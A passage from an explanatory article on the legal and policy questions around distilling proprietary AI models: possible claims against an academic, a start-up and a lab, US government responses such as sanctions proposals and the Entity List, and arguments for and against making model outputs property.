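Jurisdiction is another complication. Davidson and colleagues found that xAI's terms send disputes to Texas and DeepSeek's to Hangzhou. An American company that won at home could still struggle to collect damages from a Chinese company with few assets in the United States.

### An academic, a start-up and a lab

Suppose a university researcher with an ordinary account collects 50,000 answers from a proprietary model and publishes them. A start-up downloads the dataset and trains a commercial chatbot on it. A large lab that the provider has banned collects answers from the model itself, using accounts in false names. The table roughly assesses the provider's claims under American law.

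| Claim | Academic | Start-up | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Depends on the terms | Weak, unless it has an account | Strong, if the provider can prove who was behind the accounts |
| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secrets | Weak | Weak | Possible, if it extracted hidden reasoning |
| Computer access | Very weak | Very weak | Fairly strong |

The academic is the only one of the three who has openly accepted the terms. If the terms forbid only training competing models, publishing the answers may not break them. It is harder to judge whether training a small research model would. Davidson and colleagues found that providers' rules can be both very specific and vague, and that they change at irregular intervals, so researchers have to guess how a company will interpret them. A lawsuit is unlikely, but losing access to a model could end a research project.

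The start-up benefits from the difference between obtaining the answers and training on them. It didn't mislead anyone or get around a block, and it probably made no promise about these answers. The researcher might have published the dataset under a licence that forbids commercial use, as academics often do. But such a licence usually permits the use of something the licensor owns, and if nobody owns the answers, it may have little force against someone who never agreed to it. A cautious start-up could avoid the question by using an open-weight teacher whose licence allows distillation, such as DeepSeek-R1.

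The lab is in the weakest position because of how it obtained the answers, but it could reduce the risk by getting them from real customers. *License to Distill*, from the investment firm Variant, describes two ways of doing this. A company could offer its own service on top of Claude and record what passes through it, or users could install a browser plug-in and sell their conversations. The accounts are genuine in both cases, so the provider largely loses its claim under computer access law and has to rely on contract. Anthropic says SenseTime was already doing something similar by buying conversations from data vendors.

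### What governments have done

Because these claims are hard to bring against a foreign company, American officials have looked for other ways to respond. In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum that warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese organisations. The memorandum doesn't make distillation illegal. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, also described legitimate distillation as a "vital part" of producing open models, so the administration wasn't condemning the technique itself.

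In the same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorize the government to impose sanctions. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to prevent distillation.

In November, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. They also found that American companies are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, which sanctions on Chinese companies alone may not stop. Their recommendations include sharing threat information, building an American alternative to China's open-weight models and penalizing "illicit extraction".

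No sanctions specifically for distillation appear to have followed. The most obvious tool is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires American exporters to get a licence before supplying controlled technology to a listed company. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

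The department added seven companies to the export blacklist in November, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they were added over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China, so the decision doesn't show that the government is prepared to punish distillation.

Putting a company on the Entity List may also not stop it from harvesting a model's outputs, because querying a model requires only a working account, not the export licence needed for chips. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025, and by Anthropic's account it was still harvesting Claude's outputs in the summer of 2026.

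Restricting chips might slow these companies more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and that this interval is expected to grow to 12 months or more if the company loses all access to overseas computing power. That estimate covers only chips, so it doesn't show how much the action against distillation has contributed to any slowdown.

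### Should outputs become property?

One argument for a stronger law is that distillation could leave some companies with less reason to pay for original research. Anthropic argues that competitors can use it to acquire abilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. Existing law also gives the companies that do the original research the least protection where they need it most, against foreign companies that hide behind intermediaries.

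Better legal protection might even help users. Developers hide their models' reasoning partly because they can't stop others from training on it. If they could rely on the courts, they might show more of it, much as patents reward inventors for publishing their inventions. This is speculative, though, since a right that can't be enforced in China would give developers little reason to change.

Anthropic also argues that distillation can strip out a model's safeguards. The evidence for this is mixed, and even if it were stronger, a property right would be an odd response, because a developer could license its outputs to a careless company while stopping a careful one from using them.

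The strongest objection to a property right in model outputs is that it would bind anyone who used the text, however they got it. Under current law, someone who trains a model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs has no obligation to OpenAI, whatever DeepSeek may have done to train R1. If OpenAI owned its models' outputs, it might be able to sue everyone who later trained on R1's traces, including people who had no way of knowing where R1's abilities came from. Model-written text is also all over the web, so anyone who collects web pages for pretraining could infringe the right by accident.

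Much of the research on small datasets would have needed permission too. LIMI, AlpaGasus and the first version of s1 relied on text from proprietary models. The models' owners might have granted permission, but they could also have refused if they expected an unwelcome result or a competing open model.

Sokhansanj also argues that if the leading developers could stop others from learning from their models, a few companies with the most computing power and user data would become harder to challenge. He points out that these developers trained their own models on other people's writing and benefited from published research and open-source software. He warns that calling distillation theft in national security cases could gradually change how courts treat ordinary disputes between American companies. The chairmen of the House committees already refer to Chinese developers' use of "stolen intelligence",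 although it is doubtful that anyone owns the models' outputs.

He proposes targeting deceptive access instead. The government could help developers identify fraudulent accounts, let them share what they find, and bring cases under the computer access law when someone has evaded a ban. This would address the wrongdoing Anthropic has described without restricting academics and start-ups. But it would do little about outputs bought from willing customers, and nothing about an anonymous dataset once it is public.

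Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to measure how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities before Congress goes further. The center could check whether distillation removes safeguards and whether open-weight models already provide the same help, in which case restricting proprietary outputs would achieve little. He accepts that a serious safety risk could justify stronger measures, but such a risk would call for limits on particular abilities, and ownership of every sentence a model writes is a very indirect way to impose them.
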